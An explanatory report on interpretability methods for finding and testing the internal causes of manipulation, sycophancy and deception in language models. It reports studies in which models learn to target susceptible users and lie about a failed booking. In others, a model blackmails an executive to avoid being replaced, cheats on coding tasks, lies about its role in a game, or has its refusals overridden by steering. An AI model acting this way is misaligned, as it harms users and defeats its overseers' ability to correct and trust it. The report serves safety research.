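The second copy isn't given the conversation, so anything it gets right about this user must come from the 128 numbers. Researchers can also edit those numbers and see what changes. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with directions found this way reversed 78% of the model's answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 21% for directions taken from the ordinary activations and 13% for random ones. But it also changed 37% of the answers about the other attributes.

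Trust in AI is the attribute closest to susceptibility, but it was hard to isolate. The direction from sceptical to trusting was almost the same as the one from adversarial to benign intent, and the directions for two related attributes were close to both. The average cosine similarity among the four was 0.91, where 1 means identical. A bank's auditor who used the trust direction to check whether the chatbot represented a saver as an easy target might learn only that it represented the saver as harmless. Personality may be no easier to isolate, since Jaipersaud and colleagues had mixed results with their probes for it.

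A fixed list of attributes can also miss the one that matters. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained decoders to extract a model's assumptions about its users from its activations. They report that this worked better than asking the model directly. In their opening example, a model infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces the user's unfounded fears. This comes close to exploitation because it leaves the user worse off, but the model may just be agreeing with them.

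### Whether the reply depends on the trait

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested whether models use what they pick up from indirect cues. They generated pairs of conversations on the same topics. One of each pair contained hints about the user's race, gender or age, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, without ever stating it. Both ended with the same request for five films. For each pair, the researchers computed

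‖*h* with cues − *h* without cues‖ / ‖*h* for the request alone‖

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. They took the activations at the end of the request, in layers that activation patching had picked out.

In five models, this ratio tended to be larger when the recommendations differed more, with a correlation of up to 0.87. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations in all five models, while hints that the user was White changed them in none. The correlation is not very surprising by itself, because a cue can affect the output only by changing the activations. Removing the cue's direction while the model writes is a better test. In some models this suppressed the change in recommendations, and it worked at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that occasionally increased stereotyping. But when a conversation contained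 hints about two traits, removing one trait's direction without disturbing the other's worked only for some models and traits.

Holmov and colleagues found a similar dependence in a setting with higher stakes. Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of a set of harmful requests. When the researchers steered its representation of the user's intent from adversarial towards benign, it refused only 62% of the same requests. Steering with equal strength in random directions had a much weaker effect, as did steering along a gender direction. These controls show that the effect depends on the direction, but not that the direction represents the user. It may partly encode how harmful the request is, because the request itself was the main clue to the user's intent.

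Behavioural tests suggest that larger models also respond to who is asking. In *User Awareness in Frontier Models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report that some leading models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they recognise the user as a particular AI researcher. The effect varies by model and researcher.

Models use some of what they encode about users, but the experiments measured only film recommendations, refusals and how well an answer suited a type of user. None of these is manipulation, and tailoring an answer to the user is often helpful.

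### Does sycophancy depend on who the user is?

Sun, Jun and colleagues argue in *No Matter Who You Are* (October 2026) that sycophancy depends on whether the model is addressing someone at all, rather than on who that is. They call this quality of a text addressivity. A base model is trained only to continue text, so little in its training rewards pleasing a reader. Later training turns it into an assistant that answers someone and is rewarded for satisfying them.

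The researchers compared the base and assistant versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. To find features related to addressivity, they compared matched inputs that differed in one cue:

- the model's own chat format or an unfamiliar one;
- an instruction to respond to the user or to continue the text;
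- an opinion in the first person ("I think the answer is A") or attributed to a third party.

For each cue, the features selected were those whose average activation differed most between the two versions. As a check, the models were blocked from writing along these features' directions. In most cases, this made them worse at working out who was being addressed in a group conversation.

Steering with the features changed sycophancy in the assistants but had little consistent effect on the base models. The researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how far it validated people asking for personal advice, and how easily it gave up its position in a debate. In the Gemma assistant, 58 of 60 comparisons moved significantly in the expected direction, and in the Llama assistant 54 of 60 did. In the base models, the figures were 0 of 32 for Gemma and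 4 of 32 for Llama. Steering with the strongest feature raised the share of correct answers the Gemma assistant abandoned from 75% to 85%, while steering the other way lowered it only to 74%. Random features at the same strength did not produce the pattern.

Sun and colleagues tested whether it mattered who the model was addressing. They trained two Gemma base models as assistants with "John" in place of "user" in the chat format, then tested them with John and with five other names from varied backgrounds. The smaller model abandoned 56% of its correct answers with John and an average of 59% with the other names. The larger model abandoned 55% and 54%, and the other measures were similarly close.

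These models evidently did not learn to please only John. The paper's conclusion that identity does not matter goes further than the experiment supports, because only the user's name was varied. The experiment did not compare experts with novices, or confident savers with anxious ones. The finding is also consistent with Yan and colleagues' results, since a model could be equally inclined to please everyone and still adapt its answers to each person.

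### Training that led models to target susceptible users

The best evidence that a model can learn to exploit particular people comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users. In most experiments, another copy of the model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers then updated the model, using the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, and repeated the process.

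When every user was open to influence, the model learned several harmful behaviours. It lied that a failed booking had succeeded. It also played down the dangers of gambling or drinking to people who were undecided about them, which fits this report's definition of manipulation.

The main test of targeting used therapy-like conversations in which simulated users described temptations such as theft or drug use. Each conversation came with a profile of the user. Users whose profiles implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot rewarded the model for encouraging them, while those described as independent did not. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and give everyone else appropriate advice. This encouragement was partly sycophancy, because much of it endorsed what the user already wanted to do. The model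 scored about the same on standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks as it had before training.

Williams and colleagues wondered whether the word "gullible" had made the task too easy, so they tried other cues, with half the users susceptible:

- In one version, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the red group, and did so faster than when the profiles described character.
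- In another version, both groups began with identical messages, and the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of those with the others.

The colour experiment shows that a model needs to represent very little about a user to target them. A preference for red has nothing to do with being easy to influence, except that it predicted approval in this training. An auditor who searched the activations for gullibility could miss the representation of colour preference.

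Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and it was often willing to deceive the user for the same reason. However, written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion about intent. The approval also came from simulated users, so it is weak evidence of how the replies would affect real people.

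The same weights produced different replies for the two groups, which implies that something in the activations separates them and affects the reply, but not what that something is. The model might have a general estimate of how easily a person gives in, or only a link between certain words and a style of answer. Activation patching between two prompts that differ only in the user's profile could help distinguish these possibilities. If patching the susceptible user's activations into the other run produced harmful encouragement, researchers could look for the same signal with susceptible users whose profiles used different words. A signal that appeared only with red armbands and red shoes would be a narrow trigger, while one that also appeared when a user simply kept deferring to the chatbot would be better evidence that the model represents susceptibility itself.

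## Adding and removing directions to test what causes manipulative output

Activation patching copies a whole activation, including the topic, the tone and anything else the model has encoded at that token. Activation steering moves the activation along only one direction, such as one that represents flattery.

Researchers have steered models towards sycophancy, blackmail, dishonesty and, in a few cases, manipulation. Their experiments show that some directions can produce bad behaviour, but it is much less certain that the same directions produce it in ordinary use.

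### Computing a direction and changing it

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. Suppose researchers want a direction for hurrying the saver. They collect activations from replies in which the chatbot hurries people and from similar replies in which it does not. Two numbers per activation are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Replies | Activations | Mean |
|---|---|---|
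| With hurrying | (4, 6) and (6, 6) | (5, 6) |
| Without hurrying | (1, 3) and (3, 1) | (2, 2) |

*v* = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4)

Now the chatbot is answering a new saver, and one of its activations is *h* = (7, 1). Its score along the direction is *h · v* = 7 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 25. Researchers can change it in three ways:

- **Add the direction.** With λ = 0.5, *h* + λ*v* = (8.5, 3), and the score rises to 37.5.
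- **Subtract the direction.** With λ = −0.5, the result is (5.5, −1), and the score falls to 12.5.
- **Project the direction out.** The formula is *h* − (*h · v* / *v · v*)*v*. Here *v · v* is also 25, so the formula subtracts *v* exactly once and leaves (4, −3), whose score is 0.

Researchers normally repeat the edit at every token the model writes.

Subtraction moves every activation by the same amount, even one with no trace of hurrying. Projection removes only as much of the direction as each activation contains, which leaves a score of 0. But 0 is not necessarily neutral: the average reply without hurrying, (2, 2), has a score of 14, so projection takes the score well below its normal level. A gentler edit would reset the score to 14.

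Subtracting the averages also captures every other difference between the two sets of replies. If the hurried replies are shorter and more cheerful, *v* will partly represent short, cheerful text. Researchers try to prevent this by matching the sets closely, but they can only remove the differences they think of.

### Steering towards sycophancy, "evil" and manipulation

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied this method to character traits. Their procedure is automated, so other researchers can repeat it for new traits. They also used the vectors to predict how training data would affect a model's character.

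The trait names can be misleading. *Steering at the Source* (2026), a later paper that also extracts persona vectors, defines "evil" as "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans" out of malice. A chatbot that invents a deadline to sell a fund is manipulative but shows no malice, and a model could score high on "evil" by threatening people without manipulating anyone. The same paper defines sycophancy as a combination of praise and agreement, although the two might have separate causes.

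Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, extended the method to 50 behaviours, including manipulation, deception and sycophancy. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts to bring it out and five to bring out the opposite or neutral behaviour. They paired every prompt with 20 questions, ran the 200 combinations through Llama 3.1 8B and took the difference between the two sets' average activations at layer 15. GPT-4.1 then scored the steered replies from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

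Steering worked about as well as telling the model to show the trait. For the group that included manipulation, deception and sycophancy, the average trait score was 71.3 with steering and 69.4 with a prompt. Sycophancy was among the behaviours that gained most from steering. But across all the behaviours, relevance averaged only 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3.

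The steering strength explains part of this. As λ increased, the trait score first rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest values. Very strong steering towards manipulation therefore produces text too incoherent to manipulate anyone. Even at moderate strengths, a high trait score may be misleading, because the judge may score an obvious caricature higher than the subtle pressure that would worry a bank's auditor. Bas and Novak acknowledge this risk.

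Across the 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found no relationship between the separation of the two sets of replies and the steered trait score (correlation −0.045). More examples did help, because they made the direction less noisy and let the researchers use a larger λ before quality collapsed.

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) steered a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, using features from a sparse autoencoder. To choose the features, they had the model answer 140 personality-test items, first as a Machiavellian character and then as a kind one, and picked the three features whose activation rose most in the Machiavellian answers. The top feature was labelled "manipulation and control". They then steered the model with these features while it answered a questionnaire about 12 situations, scored from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most antisocial choice.

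The average score rose from 1.38 to 2.15 with all three features, and to 1.57 with the manipulation feature alone. A prompt that told the model to be Machiavellian raised it to 4.83. The paper reports a Cohen's *d* of 10.62 for the three-feature increase, although the score rose by only 0.77 points. Cohen's *d* divides the change by the variation between runs, and it is so large here because the five runs in each condition gave nearly identical scores.

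Berg and Lulla conclude that exploitation and deception may have separate causes in the model, because steering increased exploitation but left deception unchanged. The evidence is thin. Only two questionnaire items measured deception. One item they counted as exploitation, letting a useful misunderstanding stand, is close to deception, and its score rose from 2.0 to 3.6. They also used a game in which the model could mislead another player about two options. Its choices stayed the same in every condition, even under the Machiavellian prompt, but it also kept recommending option B when the researchers swapped the payoffs. If it ignored the payoffs, the game could hardly have detected strategic lying.

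Both studies examine behaviour closer to manipulation than most studies do, but in one an automated judge scored the replies, and in the other the model rated its own likely conduct. Neither study counted manipulative cues in conversations or measured their effect on people.

### Emotion vectors, blackmail and flattery

A model might also manipulate someone because of an internal state that is not about manipulation. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports on a search for emotion-related states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, such as "afraid" or "proud", then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. As the philosopher Williams (2026) explains in *Do bots feel bad?*, they computed the vector for each emotion by taking the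 average activation over its stories and subtracting the average over the stories about other emotions. Anthropic does not claim that the model feels anything.

The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said they had taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for advice. When the researchers raised the stated dose to a dangerous level and left the rest of the message almost unchanged, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active.

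In the main steering experiment, which concerned blackmail, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, while the released version rarely did.

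In an example from Anthropic, the "desperate" vector became most active while the model was reasoning that only seven minutes remained and deciding to blackmail the executive. To test whether the vector contributed to the behaviour, the researchers steered the model with it. Adding "desperate" raised the blackmail rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. Subtracting "calm" led to extreme replies, including one in capital letters that presented blackmail as the only alternative to death.

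Other emotions had less orderly effects. Adding a moderate amount of the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. If researchers counted only blackmail attempts, this would look like an improvement. Reducing the "nervous" vector also made blackmail more common.

Blackmail is a threat, so it is closer to coercion than to manipulation. The experiment is still relevant to manipulation because a fairly general state, something like desperation, changed how the model treated a person. The same state could in principle lead a chatbot to invent deadlines. It also may not show in the text. In a separate test on programming tasks, adding the "desperate" direction made the model cheat more often, sometimes while its writing seemed calm and methodical.

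The vectors relevant to sycophancy were those for positive emotions. Williams writes that steering towards "loving" increased it. According to *The geometry of yes*, a LessWrong post about the study, suppressing positive emotions made the model less sycophantic but harsher. This suggests that the vectors control warmth in general, with sycophancy as one of its effects. A bank that used them to stop its chatbot flattering savers might make it rude, and would not have found a cause specific to flattery.

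### Are they really emotions?

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) offers another explanation of the blackmail result. Stories about desperate characters tend to put them in desperate situations, with little time and few options. The "desperate" vector might therefore be a proxy for part of how the model represents such a situation. Adding it could still increase blackmail, because it would make the model's activations resemble those for a crisis.

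The blackmail experiment alone cannot easily distinguish the two readings, because steering should work under either. Researchers could compare the vector with one built from stories in which people face the same crises calmly. If the second vector increased blackmail just as much, the situation would be the better explanation. The answer would matter to an auditor, since a monitor for desperation might miss a chatbot that hurries savers because its prompt describes a sales target due at midnight.

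*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions whether the vectors represent emotions in any deep sense. It used static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averaging these lists over a story identified the story's emotion, out of 12 options, 41–51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing, even though the writer had been told not to name the emotion. Directions taken from a language model's activations did better, but much of what they detected was already present in the words.

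The Tylenol result is harder to explain this way, because the wording hardly changed. The word-vector test also does not undermine the finding that steering changed the blackmail rate, because it concerns reading emotions from stories. It does weaken one argument for the vectors' emotion labels, that a vector must stand for an emotion if it detects stories about that emotion on new topics.

Williams adds that the researchers found no substantially separate vectors for the assistant's own emotions, and that the model used the same ones for users and characters in stories. A high "desperate" reading could therefore come from a desperate saver, a desperate character or the role the model is playing. A monitor could raise the same alarm for a chatbot comforting a saver in financial trouble as for one about to threaten somebody.

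### Concept vectors from recursive feature machines

A subtraction of averages can miss a concept that depends on the activations in a more complicated way. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, address this with recursive feature machines, which look for the direction that most affects a trained predictor. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record activations for prompts with and without the concept.
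2. Train a predictor *f* that estimates the label of a new activation from its distance to the labelled ones.
3. At each labelled activation, compute the gradient ∇*f*, which lists how much the prediction would change if each number rose slightly. Average the products ∇*f* ∇*f*ᵀ into a matrix, *M*.
4. Use *M* to redefine distance, so that differences in influential directions count for more, and train the predictor again. After several rounds, take the direction in which *M* is largest, its top eigenvector, as *v*.

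For example, suppose the gradients at two activations are (2, 0) and (0, 1). Averaging the outer product of each gradient with itself gives a matrix with 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The predictor is more sensitive to the first coordinate of the activation, so *v* is (1, 0).

The predictor can be nonlinear, but the steering is still linear. Beaglehole and colleagues compute a direction for each layer and add it to that layer's activations at every token. They show examples of Llama-3.1-8B giving dishonest answers under this steering, some in Shakespearean English because they also added a direction for that style. Steering every layer at once is useful for control, but it cannot show which layer normally matters.

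The team later applied the method to 512 concepts, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. They used about 100 prompts with each concept and 100 without it. The concepts covered fears, kinds of expert, moods, places and personas, with no separate category for manipulation. The team also found a direction they called "anti-refusal". When they strengthened it, a model that would normally refuse gave instructions for robbing a bank. This is strong evidence that the direction can override refusal, but weak evidence about what makes an unsteered model comply with harmful requests.

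### The choice of activations changes the result

All these methods start from recorded activations, and researchers must choose which tokens to record them at. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that choice matters, using three open models and four kinds of target: mentioning a given topic, adopting a style such as flattery, refusing to answer, and giving wrong or nonsensical answers. A steered reply counted as a success only if it showed the target behaviour and remained readable. For each choice of tokens, the researchers kept the best result over many layers and steering strengths.

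| Text used to compute the direction | Success with last token only | Success with average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question, no answer | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The answers alone gave the weakest directions, even though they contained the behaviour the researchers wanted. The best direction on average came from the last token before the model began to answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering works best with activations that prepare the behaviour, while later activations partly record what the model has already written. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, averaging over the instruction, question and answer did slightly better than using the last token before the answer.

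In a second round, the researchers ended the prompts just before the behaviour would appear. For the topic of dogs, one prompt ended with "Before bed, I like to settle down with my". The version that combined an instruction with three worked examples worked best in all three models. The researchers then improved the direction by subtracting the activation for the same final question and unfinished answer without the instruction or examples, which removed what the model would have encoded anyway.

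For the saver's chatbot, the result suggests recording activations just before the chatbot writes that the fund closes at midnight. Activations from the finished sentence may work very well for recognising false deadlines but poorly for producing or preventing them. Ye and colleagues note that the persona-vector study reached a different conclusion about source text, though for only a few traits.

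The choice of activations also affects how to interpret a failed experiment. If steering with one direction does not change how often the chatbot invents deadlines, researchers may have recorded activations from the wrong tokens, so they cannot conclude that no internal state in the model leads to the tactic.

### From "can produce" to "normally produces"

Steering compares the chatbot's replies at *h* + λ*v* with its replies at *h*, but a claim about what normally causes manipulative replies concerns *h* alone. In the worked example, suppose ordinary replies score between 10 and 30 along *v*. Steering *h* = (7, 1) with λ = 2 produces (13, 9), which scores 75. If the chatbot then invents deadlines, the researchers have learned what it does at a score of 75, which it never reaches without steering.

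Even a smaller intervention, such as a patch, may act through a pathway that the model does not ordinarily use. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which studies refusal and sycophancy, therefore tests separately which components carry the effect of steering and which ones the model uses on ordinary input. Researchers who assume these are the same may monitor or edit the wrong part of the model.

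Several tests would make a causal claim about false deadlines more convincing:

| Test | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Make equally large changes in random directions | Any disturbance of that size changes the replies |
| Steer with directions for a brisk tone or for talk of risk | The direction stands for something that merely accompanies the tactic |
| Keep the score within its ordinary range | The effect needs activations that the model never produces itself |
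| Remove the direction from ordinary replies | The direction can produce the tactic but normally plays no part |
| Count other tactics, and rate coherence and relevance | The model switched tactics or stopped making sense |

Berg and Lulla's results show why the first test matters. They also asked the model about moral dilemmas, including some in which causing harm would achieve little. Without steering, the model endorsed harm in 20% of these. Adding the three antisocial features raised the figure to 48%, but subtracting them also raised it, to 40%. If the features simply controlled willingness to harm, subtracting them should have lowered the figure or left it unchanged. Perhaps any steering of that strength disrupts the model's answers to these dilemmas. Steering with random features at the same strength would have helped to show whether it does. Strength was also a problem when the researchers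 steered with five features instead of three, because the model then gave usable answers to only 3 of the 12 questionnaire items.

Removing a direction is the most direct test of what it normally does. Suppose the chatbot invents a deadline in 20% of its replies. If removing *v* cuts this to 2%, while removing a random direction leaves it at 19%, the tactic depends on *v* in ordinary use. Researchers should try setting the score to its neutral level (14 in the worked example) as well as to zero, because zero may itself be abnormal. If the rate stays near 20%, *v* is probably unnecessary for the tactic, unless another mechanism produces it once *v* is removed.

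Researchers can also compare the effect of steering with the differences among unsteered replies. Suppose unsteered replies that score 10 points higher are 5 percentage points more likely to contain a false deadline. If steering the score up by 10 points also raises the rate by about 5 percentage points, the direction could well explain the difference among unsteered replies. If steering raises the rate by only half a percentage point, most of that difference probably comes from something else that varies with the score, such as the saver's questions.

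These tests need replies from a model that nobody has told to manipulate. Bas and Novak used prompts that asked for each behaviour, and Berg and Lulla used an explicitly Machiavellian character. Their directions, like the deception probes, may therefore partly encode the instruction. Removing those directions while a chatbot with only a sales target writes its replies would show whether they also affect its output.

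## Sparse autoencoder features and whether their labels can be trusted

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands or millions of directions, called features, from unlabelled text, and a person or a language model names them afterwards. Unlike computing a direction by subtraction, this doesn't require examples of the behaviour researchers are looking for, so a bank's auditor who had never thought of false deadlines might still come across a feature for them. But the name is a guess, usually based on the texts that activate the feature, and it may not match what the feature does.

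### How an SAE splits up an activation

An SAE has two parts. The encoder converts an activation *h* into a long list of feature values, one for each item in the dictionary:

*fᵢ* = ReLU(*eᵢ · h* + *bᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is a list of weights for feature *i*, *bᵢ* is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those values:

*ĥ* = *b₀* + *f₁d₁* + *f₂d₂* + …

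Each *dᵢ* is the direction of one feature, and *b₀* is a fixed list of numbers. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to make the following as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *μ*(*f₁*‖*d₁*‖ + *f₂*‖*d₂*‖ + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty for using features, weighted by *μ*. The penalty pushes most feature values to exactly zero, which is what "sparse" means. It includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by combining tiny values with very long directions.

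Suppose *b₀* is zero and a tiny dictionary has features for dates (1, 0), sales pressure (0.6, 0.8) and fees (0, 1). The activation (7, 4) is exactly 4 units of dates plus 5 of sales pressure, but it is also exactly 7 units of dates plus 4 of fees. Training favours the first description because it uses 9 units in total, while the second uses 11. The training objective does not depend on which description matches how the chatbot computes its reply.

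In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variation in the originals. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

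The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. Common concepts were much more likely than rare ones to have their own feature. Larger dictionaries also divided concepts more finely. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. An auditor might similarly find one feature for sales pressure or several narrower ones, and might find none for an unusual tactic.

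### Naming a feature and switching it on or off

Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so a language model writes most of the labels. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes how researchers then have the language model use the label to predict how active the feature will be on other texts. The correlation between the predicted and actual values is the feature's interpretability score.

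Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activating texts for each of a few features, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Almost all the texts that most strongly activated the Golden Gate Bridge feature referred to the bridge. However, both checks concern what activates a feature, and Ronge and colleagues point out that labels produced this way do not depend on how the feature influences the model's output.

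Testing that influence requires an intervention. The standard one, called clamping, fixes a feature at a chosen value α. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the steps:

1. Run the activation through the SAE and keep the error, *h* − *ĥ*.
2. Replace the feature's value *fᵢ* with α.
3. Rebuild the activation and add the error back.

Everything except the chosen feature cancels out, which leaves

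*h′* = *h* + (α − *fᵢ*)*dᵢ*

Clamping is therefore activation steering with a strength that depends on how active the feature already is. In the example above, the pressure feature had a value of 5. Setting it to 0 turns (7, 4) into (4, 0), and setting it to 10 gives (10, 8). Ronge and colleagues describe how researchers clamped a feature for transit infrastructure in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum. When asked for the best way to reach a nearby grocery store, the model then answered "Walk across the bridge" instead of "Walk".

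### Features for flattery, deception and manipulation

Templeton and colleagues reported features related to sycophancy, deception and power-seeking, and found that changing such features changed the model's output. The programmer Willison, in a blog post also titled *Scaling Monosemanticity*, quotes three of the sycophancy features, which are for "yeah, me too" empathy, sycophantic praise and sarcastic praise. According to *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet*, a United Nations University article, clamping the praise feature to five times its normal level had an exaggerated effect. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of such features, because a model can represent lying without itself lying.

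Later work looked for features that change when training makes a model misaligned. A model trained on bad medical advice may also give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) reproduced this known side effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then measured how training had shifted the average activation just before a reply. Out of 131,072 features, it examined the 200 that best matched the shift and picked ten for each model. Claude had labelled the features based on the 16 texts that activated each one most strongly.

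Two of the ten Llama features concern manipulation. One feature's label describes people pursuing hidden goals through misleading communication. The other's label covers abusive relationships and psychological manipulation, "ranging from educational discussions about abuse patterns to explicit depictions of harm". When the researchers strengthened the second feature and asked the model what it would do as ruler of the world, it said it would isolate disobedient people and make them feel bad.

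Removing all ten features from one layer made misaligned answers less common but did not eliminate them. The ten also included features for toxic speech and for attempts to bypass safety rules, so the result does not show what the manipulation features contributed. The researchers could not explain why many of the misalignment features also became stronger, though usually by less, in a model trained on good medical advice.

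*Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025) tested a feature for good and bad faith in LLaMA3-8B. The model played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect, and a player gains the most by defecting against a cooperator. The prompt described three earlier rounds, and the experiment covered all 64 possible histories. The model's average probability of defecting in the fourth round was 47% with the feature added and 75% with it subtracted.

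The paper presents this 28-point gap as a reduction in defection, but the unsteered model defected about 70% of the time, so adding the feature lowered the rate by only about 23 points. The experiment also included a search over 2,339 features in a smaller model, Gemma-2B. In a search that large, some features will have both large effects and fitting labels by chance. In Gemma-2B, a feature labelled "trust" hardly changed the defection rate (47% and 50%), while one labelled "sacrifice" moved it between 22% and 69%. Someone choosing features by label would probably have expected "trust" to matter more. Defection in this game is also just a choice between two words, "green" and "blue", and the model has nobody to persuade.

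### Talk about manipulation and acts of manipulation

A feature labelled "manipulation" may activate on text about manipulation but not on the chatbot's own attempts to manipulate. This can be tested with four sentences from a version of the saver's case in which the fund has no deadline.

| | Manipulates the saver | Does not manipulate the saver |
|---|---|---|
| About manipulation | "Pushy sellers love fake deadlines. I don't use them, but this fund really does close at midnight." | "Some sellers invent deadlines to rush people. Take as long as you need." |
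| Not about manipulation | "This fund closes to new investors at midnight." | "This fund charges 0.8% a year and stays open to new investors." |

A feature for acts of manipulation should be active in the left column, and a feature for the topic should be active in the top row. Suppose researchers write many sentences of each kind and find that a feature's average activation is 9 and 8 in the top row and 1 in both cells of the bottom row. This is a topic feature, because the rows differ much more (8.5 against 1) than the columns (5 against 4.5). A language model would probably still label it "manipulation", since its most activating texts would all concern manipulation. A monitor built on it would flag the honest warning and miss the plain false deadline.

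As with probes, researchers can use genuine deadlines as a control by running the sentence at the bottom left with a system prompt that gives midnight as the real closing time. A feature that is equally active when the deadline is real and when it is false responds to deadlines in general. Researchers should also check what happens when the saver pastes in a scam email and asks for advice. The model only reads the texts used for labelling, so a feature may have got its label because it activates on other people's manipulation.

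The same table can classify steered replies. The Llama model's answer about ruling the world belongs mostly in the top row because it described controlling people, with little attempt to influence the user. A rise in false deadlines when the model gives ordinary advice about funds would be better evidence.

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features with labels related to deception are active when a model lies. The researchers gave 38 models the transcript of a party game in which the model secretly led one team and the other players demanded to know its side. All 38 models lied at least once. In Gemma 2, features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive during most of the lies, and only a feature for secrecy was reliably active.

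The team also tried steering Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 deception-related features, but none stopped the model from lying about its role, even at the lowest setting. By contrast, a feature for bananas did control whether the model mentioned bananas. These results are preliminary because some models played only two games, and failing to find the right feature does not prove that none exists. Still, they fit the idea that labels are more reliable for topics than for acts.

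Researchers can avoid relying on labels by choosing features based on their activations. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) picked the two features in each layer whose activations differed most between truthful and deceptive instructions. Some were almost purely on or off. One in layer 16 was active almost only under truthful instructions, and one in layer 32 was active mainly under deceptive ones. But as with the deception probes, such features may detect the instruction rather than the deception.

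DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with unlabelled features in a second experiment, where patterns across many features separated replies that carried out an insider trade from replies that refused. But the labels of the most informative features included "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". The features may simply have detected that the model was writing a trade order.

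An SAE may not be worth using if the aim is only to detect deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared probes on SAE features with probes on ordinary activations in one layer of Gemma-2-27B. The SAE probes usually scored the same or slightly lower, except on some tests that put the model under pressure to cause harm.

### Labels under stronger and combined steering

Researchers often confirm a feature's label by steering with that feature alone at one typical strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) varied both the strength and the set of features, and compared the results with those from steering along random directions. They tested three small models (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B) with open-ended questions such as "What's a question that fascinates you?"

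One Qwen feature was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Adding this feature made disclaimers rarer on questions about the model's identity, although the label implies that they should become more common. They appeared in 87.5% of unsteered replies, in 34.4% at a strength of +500 and in none at +1000. Subtracting the feature also reduced them, to 72.9% and then 3.1%. At +500 the model often replaced the disclaimer with contemplative remarks about "the nature of thought". These interventions are large relative to a typical activation in that layer, which has a length of about 1,577, and only 12 of the 96 replies at +500 were free of repetitive wording.

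The result from Gemma is cleaner. Subtracting a similarly labelled feature at a strength of 200 lowered the share of replies with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. The text was about as varied as normal. The label described when the feature was naturally active but did not indicate the second effect. It is unclear how common this is, because a search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent example.

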